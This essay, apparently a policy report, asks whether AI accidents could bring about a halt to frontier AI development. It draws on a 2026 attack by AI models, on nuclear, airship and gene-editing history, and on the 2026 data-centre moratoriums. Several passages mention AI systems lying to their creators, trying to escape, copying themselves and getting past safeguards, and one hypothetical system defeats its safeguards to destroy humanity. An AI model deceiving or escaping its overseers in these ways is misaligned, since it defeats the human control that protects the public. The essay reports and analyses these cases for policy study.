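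Even these requests met resistance. In the days before the letter came out, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was less qualified than the developers to write the rules (Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the chairman, Josh Hawley, favoured making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which censors the internet heavily, would let rogue AI agents operate freely.

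The attack therefore got legislators' attention but did not halt AI development. It may have made a halt easier to argue for later. If Congress passes a kill-switch or liability law and a worse accident still follows, opponents of a halt will have one fewer alternative to offer.

### How accidents could lead to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues explain how an accident could lead governments to halt AI development when argument has not. World leaders do not agree that AI is dangerous enough to stop. Even if they did, each would hesitate to stop first. An accident gives them all the same evidence at the same time, and it can also make one particular limit the obvious choice. If an AI system did the damage by copying itself across the internet, governments might quickly agree to ban systems that can do that. Game theorists call such a limit a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because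 each expects the others to settle on it too.

For an accident to have this effect, AI must clearly have caused it, and there must be no easy fix like the one after the invented blackout. The Hugging Face attack met the first requirement but did not appear to meet the second, because OpenAI could improve its containment and monitoring and was training again within weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to distrust such fixes. AI developers usually cannot trace bad behaviour to its source, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line and could change the spacecraft accordingly.

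The size of an accident also affects whether it changes policy. Small accidents are common but persuade few people. If an AI system killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban the technology, but such an accident is much less likely. The following figures are invented to illustrate this trade-off and do not come from Cappelen and colleagues.

| Accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then causes a ban | Both together |
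|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a ban is about 6% (1 − 0.991 × 0.97 × 0.975 ≈ 0.063). The medium accident contributes most to this total, and campaigners could gain most by preparing for it. If a draft law and a well-informed public doubled the medium accident's chance of causing a ban to 0.2, the total would rise to about 9%. Doubling the same chance for the small accident would add less than one percentage point.

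Small accidents can happen many times. If ten accidents each had a 1% chance of causing a ban, and people judged each one separately, the chance of a ban would be almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). But real accidents are not independent. People might get used to them, so that each new one matters less, or start to see a pattern, so that each matters more. Both seem to have happened in 2026. Officials ignored most of the incidents before July, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack mattered more because Mythos had already alarmed American regulators.

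Misalignment may also rarely cause medium-sized accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think weak systems misbehave in ways that people can dismiss, while a superintelligence would give nobody a chance to respond. Most medium-sized disasters would then come from misuse or from clumsy, less capable systems. Governments might respond by pursuing terrorists or fining careless companies, without stopping the race to superintelligence.

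A near-accident might also be enough for a ban, and in June 2026 the American government acted on less. Amazon had found a way around the hacking safeguards on Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos. Kahn and Forlini report that the government responded with export controls, which forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. Officials can evidently act fast on a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, but here too they relented after a fix. People who want a ban might also fake an accident, since the political effect depends on what the public believes. That would be reckless, because if anyone exposed it, people would have good reason to doubt the next real accident.

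### Why campaigners should not count on an accident

Some supporters of a halt hope that an accident will persuade others. Other supporters reply that this means hoping for people to get hurt, and that an accident probably wouldn't persuade people anyway. People can easily misunderstand an accident or blame it on something else. Deaths spread across many hospitals, for example, might at first look like a power failure in one place and a faulty update in another. By the time investigators found a common cause, most of the public would have lost interest.

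A real case of confusion came in November 2026, when technical failures disrupted American banks, airlines and technology companies within about a week. Clayton said that institutions were hurrying to patch flaws that defenders had found with AI scanners, and that some systems had not come back online as expected. The country's top homeland security official blamed ageing computers, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Both explanations could be right, since old systems are harder to patch. But stranded airline passengers would have had little reason to connect their delays with AI.

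People can also get used to things that once seemed alarming. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. When AI systems began to do both, the public mostly paid little attention. The behaviour appeared in a small share of contrived laboratory tests, and perhaps the models were only playing a role. Each later case was only a little worse than the one before, so it was hardly news. Senator Andy Kim warned at the September hearing that other cases may never become public.

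Even a very large accident might not convince sceptics that AI is an existential threat. In a study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, sceptics considered a series of AI accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe rose only from 0.10% to 0.25%. This may not mean that they would oppose a halt, since they may have expected governments to react strongly to such accidents and so reduce the danger.

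Preparation can improve these odds. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Similarly, prepared politicians could use an accident by a fairly weak AI system to win a ban on superintelligence. The Iraq example also shows that a prepared response can be a bad one.

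Campaigners can prepare for an accident partly by explaining beforehand that developers cannot reliably set a model's aims. Someone who already knows this will see a model's escape as evidence of it, while someone who doesn't may see a software bug. Campaigners can also have a bill drafted and ask officials to say publicly, in advance, what event would lead them to support a halt. Officials who have done so will find it harder to explain away the event if it happens. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* adds that somebody has to pick out the important incidents and describe them clearly to officials who know little about computers.

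None of this guarantees success, because opponents of a halt can prepare too. A company selling a defensive AI product offers a cheaper and more familiar remedy than stopping development, and can deliver it within weeks. Campaigners for a halt also lose credibility if they treat every minor failure as the start of a disaster.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents can therefore make a ban less likely. They propose that some safety work go into "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban. One way to do this is to hold the whole industry responsible rather than a few bad companies. They think people who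 take this approach may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because licensing prevents more accidents.

They do not claim that people should let any particular accident happen, since preventing it would spare its victims and may barely affect the chance of a ban. The preference for liability over licensing is still hard to defend, because it would mean more victims in return for a ban that may never come, and it would give companies a reason to conceal what went wrong. The attempt on the city in 2030 failed to change policy only because people did not know or did not care how close it had come to disaster. A better policy would be to make developers report the serious attempts their safeguards stop, which could preserve much of the warning without any deaths.

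## What accidents did to nuclear power, airships and other technologies

Supporters of a halt often point out that accidents have stopped other technologies. Cappelen and colleagues write that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima made it much harder to build nuclear reactors. Nuclear power is the most useful comparison because governments have counted reactors since the 1950s. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. Some other countries gave up nuclear power after an accident, though several have since changed their policies.

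### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives the official counts for the years before and after.

| Years | Orders | Cancelled orders | Construction permits | New full-power licences | Operable reactors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
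| 1966–1973 | 189 | 7 | 85 | 35 | 42 |
| 1974–1978 | 41 | 46 | 69 | 32 | 70 |
| 1979–1985 | 0 | 62 | 2 | 28 | 96 |
| 1986–1990 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 112 |

Orders fell from 42 in 1973 to 2 in 1978, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse. Utilities cancelled 124 orders in all, 53 of them before the accident. After it, they still finished dozens of other reactors, and nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990.

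*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) explains the fall in reactor orders mainly by economics. American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3% after oil prices jumped. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus lasted into the 1980s. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which hurt projects that took years to build before earning money. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

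Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident led to stricter rules, which delayed some unfinished reactors and made them more expensive. It also damaged the credibility of an industry that had assured people such an accident could not happen. Their argument works best for the early 1980s, when utilities had so much spare capacity that they had little reason to order a reactor. It is weaker at explaining why orders did not return later, when a buyer would have faced stricter rules and a warier public as well as high costs.

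Cappelen and colleagues add that nobody has constructed an American nuclear plant from scratch since 1979. This is true of complete plants on new sites, but not of individual reactors. Two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, according to GRS's *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), a survey by a German nuclear safety organisation. Construction of both began decades after the accident, on a site that already had two reactors. Watts Bar 2, in Tennessee, opened in 2016, 43 years after work on it began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

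Lately the main obstacle to building reactors has been cost. By the end of 2011, nine months after Fukushima, American regulators had received applications for 28 reactors, according to *Nuclear Energy*, a note in the government's energy statistics. Only the two at Vogtle have opened. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the estimated cost of the Vogtle reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and that work continued only because the federal government promised support. Two South Carolina utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017. But regulators add to such overruns when they change requirements during construction, and they wrote some of those requirements in response to accidents, so it is hard to say how much of the cost is a result of Three Mile Island.

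### What Chernobyl and Fukushima changed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, and the fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. Makarin and colleagues compared growth in the number of working reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries. In democracies, which had most of the world's reactors, growth fell by about 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country per year. In other countries, it fell by 0.3 at most.

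A study of Chernobyl's effect on nuclear power suggests that fossil-fuel interests took advantage of the public's fear. After the accident, American legislators who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became less likely than others to vote for nuclear power, especially in close votes, though there had been no such difference before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but they did not raise other safety issues more often than their colleagues. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found a sharper slowdown in nuclear power in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Companies may also have given money to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power, so the American votes alone do not prove that donations changed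 how legislators voted.

The size of Chernobyl's effect is also doubtful. Reactors open many years after they are ordered, and American utilities had ordered none since 1978, so growth there would have ended by about 1990 even without the accident. Chernobyl could still have had a quick effect by delaying reactors under construction, as the earlier version of the study found. But according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the researchers estimated a worldwide loss of 389 plants by assuming that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued. In the United States, at least, utilities had already stopped placing the orders needed to continue it.

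The slowdown in nuclear power outlasted the fear of radiation. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedes in areas with more Chernobyl fallout turned against nuclear power more strongly than other Swedes, but that this difference began to shrink in the late 1980s. Chernobyl, and later Fukushima, also led people to associate nuclear power with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An AI developer that hid an accident would invite the same suspicion.

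The Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 had little immediate effect on the world's nuclear capacity, which fell by 2% that year, according to Power Magazine's *What Worldwide Nuclear Growth Slowdown?*. Nuclear electricity output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012 but set a record in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Over roughly two decades, operators worldwide opened 104 reactors and closed 101. China opened 51 and closed none, so the rest of the world ended up with 48 fewer reactors, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Of the reactors on which work began in the past decade, 94% have a Chinese or Russian design, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

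National decisions to stop have varied in length, and not all of them followed directly from an accident.

| Country | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | New plants, under a five-year moratorium declared in 1990 | Parliament lifted the moratorium in 1993 |
| Italy | All nuclear power, after a referendum in 1987 | The last reactors closed in 1990; a second referendum blocked a return in 2011 |
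| Germany | All nuclear power, on a timetable that the government shortened after Fukushima | The last three reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Japan | Nearly all its reactors, after Fukushima | Some have restarted; 19 remained suspended in 2026 |
| Switzerland | New plants, after a referendum in 2017 | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban |
| Belgium | New plants, under a law of 2003 | Parliament lifted the ban in May 2025, though three old reactors closed that year |

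Ukraine had the strongest reason to stop. Its parliament declared a moratorium after mass protests against nuclear power, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. By 2023 the country got about half its electricity from reactors, and it now plans to build nine more of an American design.

In Switzerland, worries about blackouts and climate targets increasingly outweigh the fears that followed Fukushima, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants*. Voters will have the final say on lifting the ban in February 2027. But Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, found no company ready to build. Axpo, which runs one of the existing plants, says no single company could bear the financial risk unless the government took on most of it. Lifting a ban therefore doesn't guarantee that construction will resume.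 An AI ban would probably be easier to reverse, because developers could restart on chips they already owned.

### Airships, crops and genes

The German airship Hindenburg burned at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Passenger airship travel ended almost at once. But Britain had already given up its large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, and aeroplanes were improving so fast that they carried passengers across the Atlantic by 1939. The US Navy used smaller airships effectively to hunt submarines throughout the Second World War, so Cappelen and colleagues go too far in saying that the disaster ended airship development.

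Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops began without an accident caused by the crops. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, when mad cow disease had badly damaged trust in food regulators. Since 2015 its members have been able to ban cultivation within their borders, and more than half have. Farmers in North and South America kept planting the crops, and European farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya. The restrictions affected shoppers little, since ordinary seeds were available and the food looked much the same.

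Biologists paused some of their own work before anything had gone wrong. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume work under set conditions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these conditions into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them within a few years as experience reassured people.

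The pause lasted only about seven months, and it worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and little money yet depended on them. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

Human gene editing has a longer-lasting limit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and prominent researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on edits that children would inherit. Many countries already prohibited such edits. Editing that affects only the patient continued, and British and American regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. A clinic can easily tell whether it is treating a patient or altering an embryo. AI has no boundary this clear, because the same training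 run can improve a model's medical knowledge and its ability to hack.

### Harms that stopped nothing

Cars and polluted air together kill millions of people a year, and Cappelen and colleagues point out that cars are still getting bigger. Governments adapted to road deaths with seat belts, speed limits and driving tests rather than halting the use of cars. Most of these deaths happen one at a time, and people who depend on driving have come to accept the risk.

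The number of deaths a technology causes does not explain whether it is halted. In 2010 the US National Research Council estimated that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Germany nevertheless closed its reactors while it was still burning coal. Deaths from coal smoke look like other deaths from heart or lung disease, so they are harder to blame on an operator than a nuclear accident with a known date and place.

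COVID-19 killed millions of people within two years, but governments still prepared only weakly for the next pandemic. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and vaccines, for later negotiation. The United States did not join, but that month it suspended federal funding for some experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The pandemic may have helped bring about this narrow halt, though the halt came five years after the pandemic began and without proof that such research had caused COVID-19.

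### Which features helped, and how AI compares

Five features may separate the technologies that stopped from the ones that carried on. AI has some of them.

| Feature that makes a halt easier | AI's score | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see what caused the harm | Mixed | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models | Lost jobs and designed viruses are hard to trace to AI |
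| A substitute exists | Mixed | Today's models would stay in use under most proposed bans | They cannot deliver the advances that developers promise from stronger ones |
| Few producers | Favourable | A handful of companies train frontier models, on scarce chips | Anyone can copy a finished model, and training methods spread |
| Few people benefit | Unfavourable | Much of the profit goes to a few companies | Ordinary people use AI every day, and the companies can afford to lobby |
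| Little military value | Unfavourable | Commanders may distrust systems they cannot control | Armed forces already rely on AI, and governments fear falling behind |

Substitutes mattered in nearly every case. Airship passengers could take a ship and soon an aeroplane, and countries without reactors could burn coal or gas. Whether AI users would need a substitute depends on what a ban covers, since people who use existing models would hardly notice a ban on training better ones. Most countries that turned against nuclear power similarly banned new reactors but let existing ones keep running.

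Makarin and colleagues found that under this compromise, operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors were more likely to have accidents. Old AI models could also become less safe over time if a ban forbade repairs as well.

A halt is easier to enforce when there are few producers, but concentration can also give an industry more political power. Zeppelin, which built the Hindenburg, had little influence outside Germany. A leading AI company can hire lobbyists and threaten to invest elsewhere. The nuclear industry also had allies in government, but it faced rich opponents in the fossil-fuel industry. AI has no comparably wealthy rival that would profit from a halt. Workers and publishers who fear for their income might oppose AI, but many of them also use it.

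Military value could outweigh the other features. Civil nuclear power stalled in much of the West, but governments there kept their nuclear weapons and submarines. A ban that exempted military AI would therefore be easier to pass, but armed forces could then keep building the systems that most worry the ban's supporters. Governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they valued, usually when each could check that the others were complying.

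AI most resembles nuclear power on these features, though it would be harder to stop because a thief can copy an AI model in hours, while a reactor takes years to build and stays where it is. Nuclear history suggests that an accident could slow AI in some countries, especially if investors were already losing confidence, but it gives much less reason to expect a worldwide stop.

### What a few famous cases cannot prove

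A list of famous cases can't show how often accidents stop a technology. People remember the Hindenburg because airships disappeared after it, but they are less likely to list accidents that changed a technology without stopping it. Two Comet airliners broke apart in flight in 1954, and engineers learned to build stronger jets. A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the world went on making pesticides. If, hypothetically, serious accidents struck 100 technologies and stopped five, someone who looked only at those five and five well-known technologies that survived would conclude that accidents stop technologies half the time, when the true rate was one in twenty.

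The five features have the same weakness, because anyone who already knows which technologies stopped can find features that fit. With so few cases, another set might fit equally well. That set might include wealth, since rich countries can better afford to give up a technology. The cases also influenced one another. American newspapers wrote about Three Mile Island again after Chernobyl, and Fukushima revived memories of both, so the three accidents are not independent tests of how people respond.

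None of these halts has lasted a century, but Cappelen and colleagues want a ban on dangerous AI to last thousands of years. They call for a careful study of how accidents shape policy. Such a study would have to choose its accidents, including forgotten ones, before looking at what happened to each technology.

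## How public anger becomes a moratorium

The public backlash that most restricted the AI industry in the United States in 2026 was against data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings that house the computers for training and running AI models. People objected because they feared for their electricity bills, water and farmland, not because of an accident. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums on data centres before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*. These measures restrict the buildings but not AI training itself.

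### Three routes to a slowdown

Supporters of slowing AI have described three routes by which a government could come to do it, each starting from a different fear.

The most familiar worries about AI are everyday ones, such as losing a job to it or what chatbots and faked images will do to children. In this scenario, distrust grows until one of these worries, most likely unemployment, starts to decide elections, and politicians pass rules that slow the companies down. This could happen even if nobody involved believes that AI could kill everyone. However, it may not halt development, because voters may object only to how companies use AI and not care what they develop in private.

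Fear of extinction could produce a much stronger response. If a president or the public came to see AI as a threat to human survival, proposals that now sound extreme, such as a treaty with China to stop building superintelligence, could quickly become acceptable. A warning shot or a demonstration that frightened a few powerful people might cause this change. Even a small group of worried officials can get a government to act, as when Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute.

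A government might slow AI development for the sake of national security, though officials usually cite security as a reason to hurry. It might conclude that superintelligence would endanger the country whoever built it, because its own developers could lose control of the system or a rival might start a war rather than let them finish. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close to building superintelligence. This deterrence fails if officials believe that a rival can hide its data centres or that they can protect their own. Still, countries have sometimes shown restraint for military reasons, as in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences.

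These fears can also work against each other. Securitisation means treating a matter as a threat to national survival, which justifies exceptional measures. If officials securitise AI as a race against China, China becomes the threat, and worries about jobs or losing control of AI count for less. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed in a similar way. Both superpowers knew how dangerous nuclear weapons were, but neither trusted the other.

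Some supporters of a slowdown conclude that a government is most dangerous when it recognizes the power of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but not the risk of losing control of it. They argue that such a government will race to build AGI for military dominance, while one that has barely noticed AGI may still slow it down for everyday reasons. In their view, only a government that understands both the power and the risk will stop. They call the middle stage the "AGI awakeness valley of doom" because safety would fall as a government became aware of AGI's power, then rise again as it understood the risk.

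Campaigners who frighten officials might therefore leave the world less safe than if they had kept quiet. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely officials are to cross the valley, and on whether slowing AI for everyday reasons would have been enough to prevent a disaster.

### Did Washington race in 2026?

The American government did some of what this argument predicts. In September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Members of Congress negotiated over three bills to tighten controls on advanced technology, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to The Business Times. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills, which would slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones.

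But the government also restricted its own leading companies. After its export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities. They forced OpenAI to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These restrictions suggest the government cared about more than winning. However, both measures only limited who could use finished models, and the companies remained free to train stronger ones.

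Washington was probably not even half alarmed. Levy (2026) reports in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* that Trump defended data centres in August by pointing to the jobs and tax revenue they bring. A president who thought the country's survival depended on them would probably have said so. His government seems not to have reached the valley yet, in which case the events of 2026 don't really test the claim.

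A weakness of the argument is that it treats a government as if it held a single position on one scale. In 2026 the president wanted growth, some senators feared rogue AI agents, and governors worried about electricity. Policy depended on which of them had authority over the issue.

### From complaint to ban

Everyday worries had the most effect on construction, partly because opponents of data centres formed an unusually wide coalition, whose members did not need to agree about AI or even have an opinion of it. Developers need large sites, so they have moved into rural areas, where Levy found conservative ranchers and farmers on the same side as left-leaning environmental groups. In New Mexico, which is short of water, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, challenged the permits for wells to supply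 it. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water-rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, described farmers' fears for their water while running for the county commission as a Republican.

An issue also needs salience, meaning that voters have it in mind when they vote. Two years before the 2026 midterms, few Americans had heard of a data centre. During the general election, campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, almost all negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Before Jon Husted, a senator from Ohio, lost his election, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, quoted by Truthout, called data centres "the anchor" around his neck. The memo warned that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere would stay away from them.

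Data centres are also an easy target, because a town council that has no way to inspect a training run can still refuse a building permit. In a December 2025 poll by Blue Rose Research, Americans said they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than near a data centre. The neighbours put up with the noise and the strain on the water supply, while customers anywhere can use the AI. A town that turns down a data centre gives up some jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use chatbots.

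Finally, legislators need a measure they can pass, and many councils can impose a moratorium just by voting for it. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Senator Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums in March 2026. Truthout's later count of more than 500 also includes bans, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the number rose fast.

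### What each moratorium stops

| Measure | What it stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill, not passed | Building and upgrading AI data centres; chip exports to countries without similar laws | Work at existing data centres, including training | When Congress passes a list of safeguards and expressly ends the ban |
| New York, July 2026 | New permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Existing and smaller sites; projects with complete applications | After a year, or once the state finishes its standards |
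| Texas, August 2026 | Approvals to connect data centres to the main state grid | Sites outside that grid's region or with their own power | After an audit with no end date |
| Local bans | New data centres in one town or county | Everything beyond its boundary | Varies |

The federal bill would stop the most construction. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. It covers any data centre used to develop or run AI at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with equipment suited to AI, meaning that the site either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites.

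To end the federal moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that require government approval of AI products before release, aim to prevent job losses, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would have to be barred from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and required to create union jobs and win the consent of the communities around them. The laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over. Some of these conditions would be very hard to meet. Almost any large building, for example, does some environmental harm. Congress could also end the moratorium by repealing the act.

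Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to slow AI development and give democracy time to catch up. The export ban would support that aim by making it harder for companies to ship American chips to a country with looser laws and build data centers there. The bill was unlikely to pass in that Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium, and his party will control the committee from January.

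New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium through an executive order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July. Her officials said they would lift it once the state had finished its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The order's 50-megawatt threshold is enough power for about 37,500 homes, at Reuters' rate of about 750,000 homes per gigawatt. It is hard to tell how much the order stopped. The state had only six data centres in planning in February, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), but by May large power users, including data centres, were waiting to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand to its grid. Maine's legislature had earlier voted to halt sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, as Higgins notes in *In New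 York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*, but the governor vetoed the bill.

The Texas pause covered a much larger market. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs the main grid, to approve no more connections until they had audited every data centre in the queue. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts requested by companies in the queue, a total more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The audit covers each project's finances, owners, power, water and effect on its neighbours. The regulator had already surveyed 377 firms about power and water, but only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

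Abbott's order has large gaps. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle". It doesn't cover the about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, and it may not cover sites that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The order lists what the agencies must collect but sets no standard for passing. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out that many of the requests to connect to the grid are speculative, so a well-funded developer might gain if the audit cleared weaker projects out of the queue.

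Local voters were less cautious. In November they passed 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, by Truthout's count, and bans won 77% of the vote in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required official approval or dealt with zoning. The votes therefore show strong feeling in many places, but not how the country would vote on a national ban.

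Together these measures could slow AI by limiting the compute available to train larger models. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times. The effect on training would probably come late, since a halt to permits leaves existing computers running and developers could give training priority over serving customers. Developers can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute mentions a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia, and Elon Musk has again suggested putting data centres in space. Unless several large states act together, local bans will probably do more to raise the price of compute than to limit its supply.

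### What the polls measured

In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities. That question was as much about local development as about AI, and many people would also oppose a landfill near their homes. Reuters and Ipsos asked about the country as a whole and found that only one in three approved of the fast pace of construction. Neither question was about training more capable models. CBS News came closer to that subject in its September survey, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

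Polls also differ on how much AI affected the midterms. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Yet less than 1% named them as the most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll in October, and in a recent Gallup poll they ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes national bans on data centres, cites both lower figures.

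The results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. Someone who voted mainly on the cost of living might also blame data centres for her electricity bill. She would then be likely to support a moratorium while her bill is rising, but perhaps not afterwards.

On a broader question in NBC's state polls, 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi agreed that AI would hurt society. Voters who gave AI more weight were also more likely to choose Democrats. This doesn't prove that the issue changed their vote, since people who already preferred the Democrats may have adopted the party's complaints about data centres.

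### Letters from experts and staff

Public letters have called for limits on AI development more directly than voters have. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. Developers did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

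In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that letter, published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Governments would lift the ban only after scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and only with "strong public buy-in". The second condition would let the public keep the ban even after scientists were satisfied, but the statement gives no way to measure either condition. Sanders's data-centre bill quotes both texts among its reasons, although its binding sections deal with buildings and chip exports.

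Employees of the leading developers made a more modest request in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier development, and were especially worried about recursive self-improvement. More than 1,200 people signed the letter, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

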